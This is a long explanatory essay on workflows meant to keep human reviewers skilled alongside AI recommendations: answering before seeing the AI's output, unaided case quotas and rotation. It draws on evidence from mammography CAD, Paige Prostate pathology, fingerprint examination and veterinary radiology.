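# Judging before the AI answers, and keeping some cases free of AI: how review workflows try to keep reviewers skilled

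## How the three designs work and what they are meant to protect

In a growing number of jobs, including reading medical scans and settling insurance claims, a person decides individual cases with an AI system's recommendation on the screen. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Google, where AI generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it. The person is there because the system sometimes gets a case wrong, receives a case unlike those it learned from, or goes down. The person must therefore still be able to judge a case alone, but someone who spends the day reading AI answers gets little practice at it.

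Three workflow designs try to give reviewers practice at judging cases themselves. Under independent-first judgment, the reviewer records an answer before the AI's output appears. Under an unaided quota, reviewers decide a fixed share of real cases, preferably chosen at random, with no AI output. Each of these is called an unaided case. Under rotation, some staff work manually for a scheduled period while others work with the AI, and then they swap. Employers already use similar measures. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that a worker must handle without AI before getting access to it, and protocols that require the worker to commit to a judgment before consulting the system.

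### An idea from the control room

The worry that automation erodes people's skills is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator monitored it, ready to take over if something failed. Monitoring doesn't exercise the skills needed to take over. Physical skills deteriorate with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and discovers this when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it isn't used often. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of staff would not have.

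Her remedy takes up two sentences. "One possibility", she wrote, is to let the operator "use hands-on control for a short period in each shift". Then: "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." She reported no trial of the idea, gave no length for the short period, and didn't claim that the plant would run any better during it. The purpose was purely to maintain the skill. (Some operators apparently wanted the practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.)

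Rotation is the modern design most similar to this proposal, although Bainbridge suggested that every operator take a short turn in every shift, while rotation usually involves longer, less frequent periods. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that aviation has a looser version, in which airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good.

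### One claims examiner, three workflows

In an invented example used here and below, an examiner at a motor insurer decides 40 claims a day. For each claim she reads the driver's statement, looks at the photographs and the repair estimate, and then pays, refuses, or refers the file to the fraud team. The insurer installs a model that recommends one of these three decisions. In the usual arrangement, called AI-first, the recommendation is already on the screen when she opens the file. If it is "pay", she reads the file with "pay" in mind before she enters her decision.

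In independent-first judgment, the reviewer reads the file and enters her own decision before the software shows the model's recommendation. If she enters "refer" and the model recommends "pay", she then has to reconcile the two. Radiology has terms for when the computer output appears. In second-reader use, it appears only after a full unaided reading, while in concurrent use it is visible from the start.

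Under a 5% unaided quota, the software picks two of the reviewer's 40 daily claims at random and shows no recommendation for them. Her decisions on those two claims stand. Over 220 working days, she decides 440 of 8,800 claims unaided. For the rest, she sees the AI's recommendation first, unless the insurer combines designs.

Rotation would switch the model off for a stretch, say two weeks a year, while her colleagues keep it. That gives her 400 unaided claims, nearly as many as the quota does, but all in one block. Blocks suit some jobs better than others. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person can't build up that feel if the manual work comes in short, separate pieces. Insurance claims have little to do with one another, so an insurer loses less by scattering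 the unaided ones.

### What the employer still has to settle

Two insurers could both say they use independent-first judgment and run quite different workflows. They might, for example, ask the examiner to record different things. Clicking "refer" takes a second. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026), a framework for medical AI that has not yet been tested, would invite the clinician to note several possible diagnoses, the findings that would distinguish them, and a level of confidence in the leading one. This preserves much more of the clinician's thinking but takes much longer. Even then, requiring an entry doesn't guarantee that the person thinks about it. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that making operators keep a log was a classic way to force them to pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

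The first answer may also be optional. In Greengrass's framework, a clinician who offers no provisional view still gets the AI's, and urgent cases, such as a suspected stroke, skip the step. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested one strict and two milder variants in an experiment where lay people replaced the most carbohydrate-heavy ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. In the strict variant, "update", participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision. In "wait", they looked at a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared, and in "on demand", they saw it only if they clicked a button. The two milder variants record no first answer, so they are not independent-first judgment in the full sense.

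Locking the examiner's first answer preserves a record of what she thought on her own, because she can't overwrite "refer" after seeing the AI's "pay". But it also makes her first guess permanent, so it matters who can read it. Greengrass would keep such records away from line managers, appraisal and disciplinary proceedings, because clinicians who expect to be judged on their provisional thoughts will stop writing down their doubts. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gives some experimental reason to worry about an audience. When participants cared how they looked to others, they turned down AI recommendations in favour of worse judgments of their own, and performance fell by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2%. An examiner may likewise defer to the AI less often than she should if she knows her supervisor can count how often she does it.

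In that experiment, participants could change their answer only when the AI disagreed with it. An employer might instead always allow revision, or forbid it and pass disagreements to someone else.

The main choices for the unaided quota are its size and who picks the cases. If the examiner picks, she can choose easy ones. If a manager sends her the claims on which the model is unsure, she gets hard ones, and a comparison between her unaided and aided accuracy then reflects the difficulty of the claims as much as her skill. Drawing cases at random avoids both problems. Ong and colleagues propose "manual proficiency quotas" for clinicians, with results on the no-AI cases serving as a baseline for detecting drift in the human and in the AI. They do not specify a percentage or a selection rule. They also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, which would be a better test than scheduled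 breaks of whether staff are ready to work without it.

The size of the quota matters, especially for rare kinds of claim. If the examiner gets 90% of her 440 unaided claims right, the insurer knows her true accuracy to within about three percentage points either way, which is decent. But if one claim in 50 is fraudulent, only about nine of the 440 will be, which is too few to tell whether she still recognises fraud. A quota big enough for practice on ordinary claims may be far too small for the rare ones, and the rare ones may be the reason for keeping a human at all.

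One measure that Singh and colleagues list is to require newcomers to complete a minimum number of unaided cases before they get access to the AI. This makes sure that beginners acquire the skill, but because it is not a running quota, it does nothing to help them keep it years later.

Finally, the employer decides whether the reviewer ever sees the AI's answer to a case she decided alone. With independent-first judgment she normally does, because the AI's answer comes next. With a quota or a rotation, the employer can show it once her decision is final, hold it back for a later review, or never show it.

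### Errors in today's decision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to Greengrass, people either miss a problem because no alert appeared or drop a correct judgment because the system contradicted it. Researchers who want to count such events use the term "reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and underreliance as rejecting AI advice that is right. For example, a reviewer overrelies on a model by following its recommendation to pay a claim for a collision that two drivers staged. Both terms describe what people do in particular cases, not how much they trust the system, since a person may distrust it and still have to follow it.

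If the examiner pays the staged claim in an AI-first workflow, nobody can tell whether the model talked her out of "refer" or whether she would have paid anyway. A first answer on record makes the difference visible. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the possibilities like this:

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
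| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Where the first answer and the AI agree, the paper adds, nobody can infer reliance at all.

This is why researchers use independent-first judgment as a measurement tool. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol, in which participants decide in more than one step, and only four used a concurrent one (some used both). Twenty of the 22 also tested novices. Much of the evidence on overreliance therefore comes from novices whom the experiment had slowed down. By contrast, according to *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), people tend to assume that users in real workplaces look at the recommendation and then decide.

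For the decision at hand, the case for answering first rests mostly on anchoring, the pull that the first answer a person sees or gives has on their final one. *When is using AI the rational choice?* represents this pull as a weight on the AI's recommendation. Suppose the examiner would estimate a repair at £3,000 on her own, the model's estimate is £2,000, and the weight is 0.4. She ends up at £2,600, whether or not the model's estimate is well founded. The paper applies this weight only when the person sees the recommendation before judging, so answering first removes it.

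AI advice also influences experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared estimates that pathology experts made independently with estimates they made with AI advice. The experts gave their own assessments slightly more weight than the AI's, but they systematically moved towards the AI's estimates, whether this made the final estimates better or worse. Time pressure strengthened the effect.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* describes anchoring as starting from an initial judgment and adjusting too little when new evidence arrives. By that description, the examiner's own "refer" should also act as an anchor, but the paper's anchor weight leaves this out. Judging before seeing the AI's answer may therefore replace some overreliance on the AI with some underreliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right when it and the examiner disagree.

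### Skill that has to last

Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person already had, through lack of unaided practice. The best-known field evidence comes from Polish clinics, where the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics introduced AI. The ADR is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding contested, partly because the patients before and after differed. Trainees risk never acquiring the skill because the AI always supplies the solution. Greengrass calls this never-skilling, and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls it upskilling inhibition. Mis-skilling occurs when a person absorbs the AI's mistakes and later repeats them unprompted.

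A veteran who has lost a skill and a recruit who never had it can perform equally badly on a single unaided test. Greengrass predicts that the veteran will relearn the material quickly on re-exposure, while the recruit will have to learn it from the beginning. If he is right, a modest quota of AI-free cases might be enough to restore the veteran's skill, but the recruit would need teaching.

The simplest proposed mechanism for preserving a skill is practice at producing an answer. An examiner checking whether "pay" is plausible only has to look for something wrong with it, but to reach "pay" from the file alone, she must work out which details matter. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026), an opinion piece, warns of clinicians "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch". Four decades earlier, Bainbridge made the same complaint about operators who follow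 a computer's advice, saying they get no practice in being "intelligent". On Greengrass's reading, memory research suggests that disuse weakens retrieval sooner than it erases what a person has stored. The examiner would then begin to confuse similar kinds of claim, such as staged and careless collisions, long before she forgot what a staged collision was.

Independent-first judgment gives reviewers practice at deciding without AI on every claim, while a 5% quota of AI-free claims gives it on one in 20. The practice may not be equally good, however. A reviewer who knows that the model's answer will appear in ten seconds may put down a rough guess and wait. If she does think the claim through, the insurer pays for both her own decision and the work of checking it against the model's. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the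 operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

The other mechanism is feedback. According to Bainbridge, practical knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on how well it worked. The examiner seldom gets that feedback, because a fraudulent claim that she paid will usually stay paid. Seeing the model's answer next to her own at least shows her where they differ, and she can reopen the file to find out why. But the model's answer is only a second opinion and may be wrong. Deferring to it when it is wrong can lead to mis-skilling, and when she and the model make the same mistake, their agreement reassures her. An unaided case with no answer revealed afterwards gives her practice but no feedback to correct her mistakes.

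### Two aims, two kinds of evidence

A design can improve today's decisions without preserving the examiner's skill, or preserve her skill without improving today's decisions. If answering first keeps her from anchoring on the model's answer, her decisions improve immediately, before her skill has had time to change. An unaided quota is meant to preserve her skill, even though it can make today's decisions worse. Say she gets 94% of claims right with the model and 90% without. Her 440 unaided claims a year would then contain about 18 more wrong decisions than if she had used the model.

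Suppose the model is unavailable for 2% of all her claims, or 176 a year, and the quota keeps her unaided accuracy six percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. The quota then prevents about 11 errors a year. On these made-up figures, protection against breakdowns isn't enough to justify the quota. It would also have to make her better at catching the model's mistakes on ordinary days, or be useful for showing her employer how good she still is.

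Singh and colleagues model a general version of this trade-off over two periods. A firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. More involvement lowers output now but raises the worker's skill in the next period, when the firm will need it if the AI fails. If workers stay put, the firm involves its least skilled people most, because they have the largest gap to close and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. If workers can leave for jobs that teach them more, the firm may instead involve its most skilled people most. The model assumes that involvement preserves skill, so experiments are needed to test whether a particular workflow does so.

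Most experiments don't test whether reviewers stay skilled. Buçinca and colleagues found that their forcing designs, taken together, significantly reduced overreliance, but they measured decisions people made with the AI at hand, not whether those people would be any better at the task without it a month later. People's work with AI can even hide how well they would do without it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted half averaged 50% and the others 67%. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist Lenharo interviewed, spoke of a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning". The trial supports the concern about skills, but it compared AI with no AI and tested none of the three designs, so it doesn't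 show whether they help.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares AI help to a scaffold that holds up the output whether or not the person has the skill, so a lack of skill shows only when the scaffold is removed. The second aim should therefore be measured by unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical studies, Sánchez (2026) calls for researchers to measure assisted and unassisted performance directly, and describes the current evidence of skill loss as a signal from single or design-limited studies. He also describes a good habit of reliance, in which the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, but presents it as part of a conceptual scheme whose effects nobody has estimated. Estimating them would require having one group answer before seeing the AI's answer and another work AI-first,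 both for an extended period, and then testing both groups on comparable cases without AI.

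## Rules that require a reading on record before the computer's answer

Regulators and forensic experts began asking reviewers to record their own judgment first before any such experiment existed. US medical-device rules introduced the practice in mammography in 1998 and in prostate pathology in 2021. Fingerprint examiners came under pressure to adopt it after the FBI matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to the wrong man. All of these rules aimed to improve accuracy by reducing missed cancers and false matches. The stated reasons did not include keeping people skilled, and none of the studies below measured whether people stayed skilled.

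The fingerprint rule also demands more, because the examiner has to write down the first judgment. The doctors have to reach a judgment before they look at the computer's output, but they don't have to record it, and nobody else can check an unrecorded judgment.

### Mammography: a full reading, then the marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a medical image. On a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, these spots are masses or microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CAD system called the ImageChecker M1000. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* entry, the radiologist was to consider the marks after finishing the initial reading. In 2002, the FDA approved a competitor, the MammoReader, with almost the same wording.

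In second-reader use, the radiologist first reads the mammogram without the computer's marks and forms an opinion. She then switches on the marks, looks again at each marked place and makes a final assessment. The FDA summaries for two later products, which appear in Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*, contain the same two-step instruction. None of these descriptions mentions saving the first opinion.

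The FDA's stated purpose for the ImageChecker was to reduce "observational oversights", meaning places on the mammogram that deserved a second look and didn't get one. Reading the mammogram before seeing the CAD marks also limits the damage when the software misses a tumour, because a radiologist who has already searched the whole image has had a chance to find it, unlike one who looks only where the marks are.

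Missing CAD marks do influence readers. In AuntMinnieEurope's *cars report cad prompts range of behaviors in readers*, the researcher Eugenio Alberdi said that readers were less likely to recall a woman for further tests when CAD had marked nothing, whether or not she had cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) cites a large study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked.

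Using CAD as a second reader takes longer than reading without it, because the radiologist reads the mammogram as before and then reviews the CAD marks. *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography* (2010) timed five radiologists on 267 screening mammograms from their normal work and found that reviewing the CAD images added 19% to the reading time. At that rate, a radiologist who used to read 60 mammograms in a session would read about 50. She could easily recover the time by looking at the marks early and searching less.

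### What radiologists did with the rule

In Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice*, breast radiologist Liane Philpotts advised colleagues never to use CAD as a "prescreener" and to leave it for the last step of the reading.

In *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment*, Zheng, Chough and colleagues (2006) watched ten experienced radiologists read 635 mammography examinations during clinical work. For microcalcifications, most used CAD almost exactly as Philpotts said they shouldn't. Only a few systematically scanned all the images with a magnifying glass, and areas without marks got little attention. When CAD had marked one cluster, the radiologists searched the complete set of images for others in fewer than 15% of cases. Three radiologists did most of the careful searching. They volunteered that they were exceptions and that they thought they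 were slower than their colleagues.

For masses, however, the majority often dismissed the marks, especially when a mark appeared on only one view of the breast. The instruction was the same for both kinds of finding, so it can't explain the difference, but trust in the software might. According to the Dutch researchers in AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, most radiologists agree that CAD is helpful for microcalcifications, which it is good at detecting. Although they knew someone was watching them, the radiologists in this case seem to have skimped on their own search where they expected the software to do it well. That is a reasonable way to save time if the only goal is to get through the day's images, but it removes the independent reading that the FDA had in mind.

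Meanwhile, CAD had become standard. Lehman and colleagues report that US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) did not make radiologists more accurate when Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms read with it and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologists flagged, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations that they correctly read as negative, was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. With CAD, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 against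 0.9), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that often shows up as microcalcifications, but they did not find more invasive cancers.

Earlier comparisons in US community practice hadn't shown a benefit either, but they could be criticized for being small, concentrating on older women and including radiologists who were still learning to use CAD. Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with the software and got the same result. They also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, in which CAD led radiologists to recall more women without significantly increasing the number of cancers found.

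The most awkward result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Strict second-reader use shouldn't lower sensitivity, because a radiologist who completes her own search and then uses the marks only to add findings catches every cancer she would have caught alone. A real drop would mean that the marks, or their absence, had influenced her own search or led her to dismiss a suspicion.

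The drop may not be real, though. Nobody assigned mammograms to CAD at random, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup. They also sorted readings by whether the radiologist used CAD, not by when she looked at the marks. Their study therefore evaluates CAD as radiologists used it, and can't show whether second-reader use would have worked if they had consistently read that way.

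### Products that dropped the order

Some later breast-imaging software was designed without a separate first reading. Digital breast tomosynthesis produces a stack of thin slices through the breast, which takes much longer to read than an ordinary mammogram. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for one tomosynthesis product describes software that enhances five detections in each stack and blends them into a flat, synthetic image of the breast, without adding marks. A radiologist can't read that image unaided, because the software has already changed what stands out.

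Concurrent use of CAD is attractive because it saves time. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Decrease in interpretation time for both novice and experienced readers*, tested it on 100 tomosynthesis cases, 70 of them with cancer. Reading time fell by 14%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%*. The saving was larger in breast ultrasound. Radiology Business' *Radiologists can reduce ABUS interpretation time by using concurrent-read CAD system* reports that readers took 3 minutes 33 seconds per case on average without CAD and saved slightly over a minute with it, and that their accuracy was statistically no worse. These are different kinds of image from the 2010 mammograms, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But concurrent use shortened the work, whereas second-reader use lengthened it, and that difference matters to anyone running a clinic.

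The Dutch group's interactive system hides the software's marks until the radiologist clicks on a spot that worries her, then shows whether the software also flagged that spot. Readers detected malignant masses more accurately this way than with ordinary CAD marks. In a separate test of interactive CAD, mean sensitivity rose from 25.1% without it to 34.8% with it, while reading time barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds per case.

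With the interactive system, the radiologist judges each spot independently first, because she has to find it suspicious before she can see the software's assessment. But she won't ask about a tumour she hasn't noticed. The FDA originally approved CAD to help with those missed tumours, whereas the interactive system helps her interpret what she has already seen.

### Paige Prostate: recorded in the study, only decided in routine use

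Pathologists diagnose prostate cancer by examining slivers of tissue from a needle biopsy, either under a microscope or as scanned images. The software Paige Prostate examines the scanned image and, if it detects something suspicious, marks the one point most likely to be cancer. The FDA authorised it in September 2021 and called it the first AI-based software of its kind. The authorisation came through the De Novo route, which is for types of device with no equivalent on the market.

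The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, describes one way of handling the first diagnosis in the study that supported the application and another for pathologists using the product.

In the study, 16 pathologists, two of them specialists in the field, read 527 slide images, each from a different patient. Of these, 171 showed cancer and 356 did not. About half of the cancers were deliberately chosen to be hard, with half a millimetre of tumour or less. Each pathologist read an image unaided, then immediately read it again with Paige's result on it, and entered classifications ("cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information") in an electronic form. The FDA's tables compare the unaided answers with the aided ones, so the first answer was clearly on record. The summary does not mention a lock to stop a pathologist from going back and changing it.

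When "defer" was counted as a catch along with "cancer", average sensitivity rose from 89.5% on the first reading to 96.8% on the second, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). The gains varied widely among readers. One generalist went from 73.1% to 97.1%, while one of the specialists went from 93.6% to 94.2%. Specificity went from 88.4% to 89.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

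Comparing the two recorded answers shows where the gain came from. On the first reading, the average pathologist called 18 of the 171 cancer slides "no cancer". After seeing the software's output, she changed 13 of those answers, mostly to "defer". She abandoned fewer than one correct suspicion of cancer. So she relied too heavily on the software for very few of these slides, although she had few opportunities to do so. In a separate accuracy test, the software wrongly called only nine of 311 cancer slides benign.

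The study can't show that the order of reading produced the gain, because no group saw Paige's output first. No group took a second look without the software either, so some of the 13 corrected slides may have needed only another look. The FDA also expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%" in practice. A patient typically has 12 to 14 tissue samples, so a cancer missed in one will often turn up in another. Outside the study, pathologists can also order extra stains when in doubt.

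In routine use, the software processes each image in the background as soon as the scanner has produced it, so its output is ready when the pathologist opens the file. She must review the whole image and decide on a diagnosis before activating Paige Prostate to see that output. (The instruction lists the possible diagnoses as "cancer" and "defer", which must be a slip, because a later step covers what to do after "no cancer".) If she had decided on "no cancer" or "defer" and the software has found something, she gets a prompt to re-examine the image and may then change her original diagnosis.

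No step in the sequence requires her to record her diagnosis before she activates the output, and the summary describes nothing that would prevent her from activating it early. One prompt depends on her diagnosis, which might suggest that she has entered it somewhere. The unaided diagnosis comes first in both the study and the label, but only in the study was it clearly recorded.

The FDA's classification order for Paige Prostate also covers later devices that are substantially equivalent to it. The order's special controls require a study of pathologists working with and without the device, and labelling that presents the software as an adjunct to a complete standard evaluation of the slide. They don't require the pathologist's own reading to come first, so a later product could presumably show its output from the start if the FDA accepted the evidence for it.

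Galen Second Read, another prostate product, is meant to identify cases that a pathologist initially diagnosed as benign and that need another look, according to Innolitics. The pathologist therefore has to make a diagnosis before the software can flag anything. The hospital doesn't need to trust her not to look at the software's answer first, but this kind of check covers only the cases she diagnosed as benign.

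### Fingerprints: marking the print before seeing the suspect's

A latent print, the kind left at a crime scene, is often partial and smudged. An examiner compares it with an exemplar, a print collected deliberately from a known person. A database search returns the exemplars most similar to the latent print, so even the wrong person's print can look very much like it.

This is how the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, as the source of a print in the Madrid case. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) summarises the US Justice Department Inspector General's review of the error. The first examiner had marked seven points on the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them to agree better with Mayfield's. After finding about ten points of real similarity, the FBI examiners began to see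 further features that "were not really there" but that Mayfield's print had suggested to them.

The recommended remedy is a fixed sequence. In the version from the Inspector General's 2011 follow-up report, examiners must finish analysing the latent print and write down their findings before they see a known person's print. They may change their minds afterwards, but they must separately document anything different they rely on. Some in the field disagree, arguing that examiners should be free to go back and forth between the two prints, which every comparison requires to some extent.

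Ulery and colleagues used software to enforce the sequence. They gave each of 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints. The examiner saw the latent print alone, marked its features (mostly minutiae, the places where a ridge ends or splits) and rated how useful the print was. The software showed the exemplar only after these steps. The examiner could then revise the earlier marks, and the software logged every revision.

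The examiners revised a great deal. When they decided that two prints came from the same person, they had added or deleted minutiae 90.3% of the time. Every one of the 170 did it at least once. What they were looking at made a large difference:

| Pair and decision | Comparisons with added or deleted minutiae | Minutiae added, relative to the first marking |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, examiner identified | 90.3% | 21.1% |
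| Same person, examiner undecided | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Different people, examiner undecided | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different people, examiner excluded | 28.1% | 4.6% |

In the second and third rows, examiners reached no conclusion, yet they added minutiae at nearly three times the rate when the exemplar came from the same finger as when it didn't. Seeing a matching print evidently leads examiners to notice details in the latent print that they hadn't marked before.

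Many of these changes are harmless, and some are useful. A blurred detail can make more sense next to a clean print of the same finger, and examiners agreed somewhat more about the minutiae after the comparison than before. A panel that reviewed a sample of the changes found most of them reasonable, but was less satisfied with those that made up for a poor first analysis and with the occasional feature that nobody could have detected without seeing the comparison print.

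Some identifications relied heavily on minutiae that examiners marked only after seeing the exemplar. Examiners declared a match on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae in 140 cases, and in 85 of those they had marked fewer than six of the corresponding minutiae before seeing the exemplar.

The study contained one false identification. The examiner marked 17 minutiae on the latent print, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 new ones after seeing the exemplar. The examiner rated the comparison "easy". Ten other examiners were given the same pair, and none called it a match. Ulery and colleagues found that such extensive changes don't reliably indicate error. Examiners sometimes made them on the way to a correct identification, and in an earlier study by other researchers, some false matches involved no extensive changes.

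Writing things down also seems to have changed examiners' decisions. Examiners rated some latent prints as good enough only to rule a person out. When such a print was compared with its true match, they still declared an identification 26% of the time, compared with 1.8% in an earlier study by the same group that required no marking. The gap remained among 83 pairs that appeared in both studies (24% against 3%). The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that marking corresponding features led examiners to see more potential in a poor print. These identifications were correct, but the same effect would be dangerous with a similar-looking print from the wrong person.

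All examiners in the study worked in the enforced order, so the study doesn't show whether the order prevents errors. Error rates were similar to those in the group's earlier work. The order did provide a record of how examiners reached each conclusion.

### Enforcing the order

Outside the experiment, fingerprint examiners work under much looser rules. The field's US standards body told them to document both the first analysis and any later re-analysis. But according to Ulery and colleagues, the standards left most details unspecified and were "unenforced". Many agencies don't mark up prints at all, or do it only for database searches. In some, examiners mark just enough features to justify moving on to the comparison. When British fingerprint bureaux had to seek accreditation under the ISO 17025 laboratory standard, they had to change their paperwork, but the accreditation body also prescribed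 no particular method.

Software can make the required order hard to skip. The program that Ulery and colleagues used didn't show the exemplar until the examiner had finished with the latent print. With mammography and Paige Prostate, the order depended on the doctor's self-discipline, which can fail, as it did among the radiologists whom Zheng and colleagues watched. Self-discipline is also harder to keep up with a full worklist. A careful first reading takes minutes that a radiologist's manager can count, while nobody notices if she skips it. If she does, a cancer that she would have found by searching properly may come to light a year later, if at all.

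Even when software enforces the order, the claims examiner can enter a rough guess and wait for the model's answer. Logging her first answers and the time she spent on each could help the insurer notice this. If her first answers become quicker and less accurate over six months while her final answers stay just as accurate, she has probably stopped treating the first answer as her own decision. The insurer couldn't see this from her final decisions alone.

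Somebody also has to read the log. The examiner who made the false fingerprint match kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, and deleted 7.5 per comparison when the median examiner deleted 0.7. A supervisor who had seen those numbers could have stepped in before the error. Ulery and colleagues propose software that flags unusual comparisons and examiners for a further check or more training. That seems a better use of the log than treating each change as a fault. If revising a first judgment counts against people, they can protect themselves by marking very little at first, or by refusing to change a judgment they now know is wrong. Greengrass's proposal to keep clinicians' first thoughts from their managers would ease the fear of being penalized, but it would also make this supervision harder. An employer could give the log to a quality team with no say over pay or discipline.

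Such records would also have been an easy way to start measuring skill, but unfortunately the medical rules didn't require them. If every pathologist using Paige Prostate had to save her diagnosis before seeing the output, her hospital could track the accuracy of her first readings from year to year. This would be an imperfect measure of her unaided performance, because she might try less hard knowing that help was coming. A steady decline would still be a reason to test her on slides without AI.

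The study of Paige Prostate recorded each pathologist's unaided reading of a slide only once, and Ulery and colleagues likewise tested their examiners at a single point in their careers. The mammography data came closest, by accident, to testing whether unaided reading keeps reviewers skilled. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of their mammograms, which left some of them with something like a small unaided quota. They did well on the mammograms they read without CAD. But Lehman and colleagues didn't track the radiologists' unaided accuracy over years of CAD use. Their comparison of readings with and without CAD therefore can't show whether the unaided 7% kept the radiologists in practice, or whether they had been even better before CAD arrived.

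## Experiments on whether the professional or the AI should answer first

The regulators and forensic experts who wanted people to judge first expected this to improve their final answers. Researchers have tested this with veterinary radiologists and with doctors by giving two groups the same cases and the same AI, with one group seeing the AI's output before answering and the other afterwards. The final answers of the people who answered first were no more accurate overall in either experiment. The radiologists who answered first followed the AI less often, which seems to have helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

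### Veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs. For every image, they marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent and noted whether they would want a colleague's opinion on it. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside any that scored 60% or more. Radiologists in the AI-first group saw this output from the start. Those in the independent-first group filled in the whole list, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their answers.

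Nineteen radiologists finished the study, 11 in the AI-first group and eight in the independent-first group. Fogliato and colleagues balanced the groups for years of experience and for earlier work labelling images for AI, but they don't describe the assignment as random. They favoured images on which radiologists tend to disagree, and they counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it.

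| | AI-first | Independent-first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding as present when the AI had flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI had not flagged it | 7% | 8% |
| Correct on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The "clear-cut" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so the panel's verdict on them is the most trustworthy. Overall, answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the independent-first group. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were too small for an experiment of this size to confirm. When the AI was wrong, the four-point advantage of answering before seeing its answer could be due to chance.

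A clearer sign of the AI's pull comes from findings close to the 60% line. A finding that the AI scores at 58% is hardly different from one that it scores at 62%, but only the second gets a red triangle. In the AI-first group, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the line as present and 48% of those just above it. In the independent-first group, the share went from 25% to 40%. (Some of this smaller jump must have had another cause, because these radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the triangles.)

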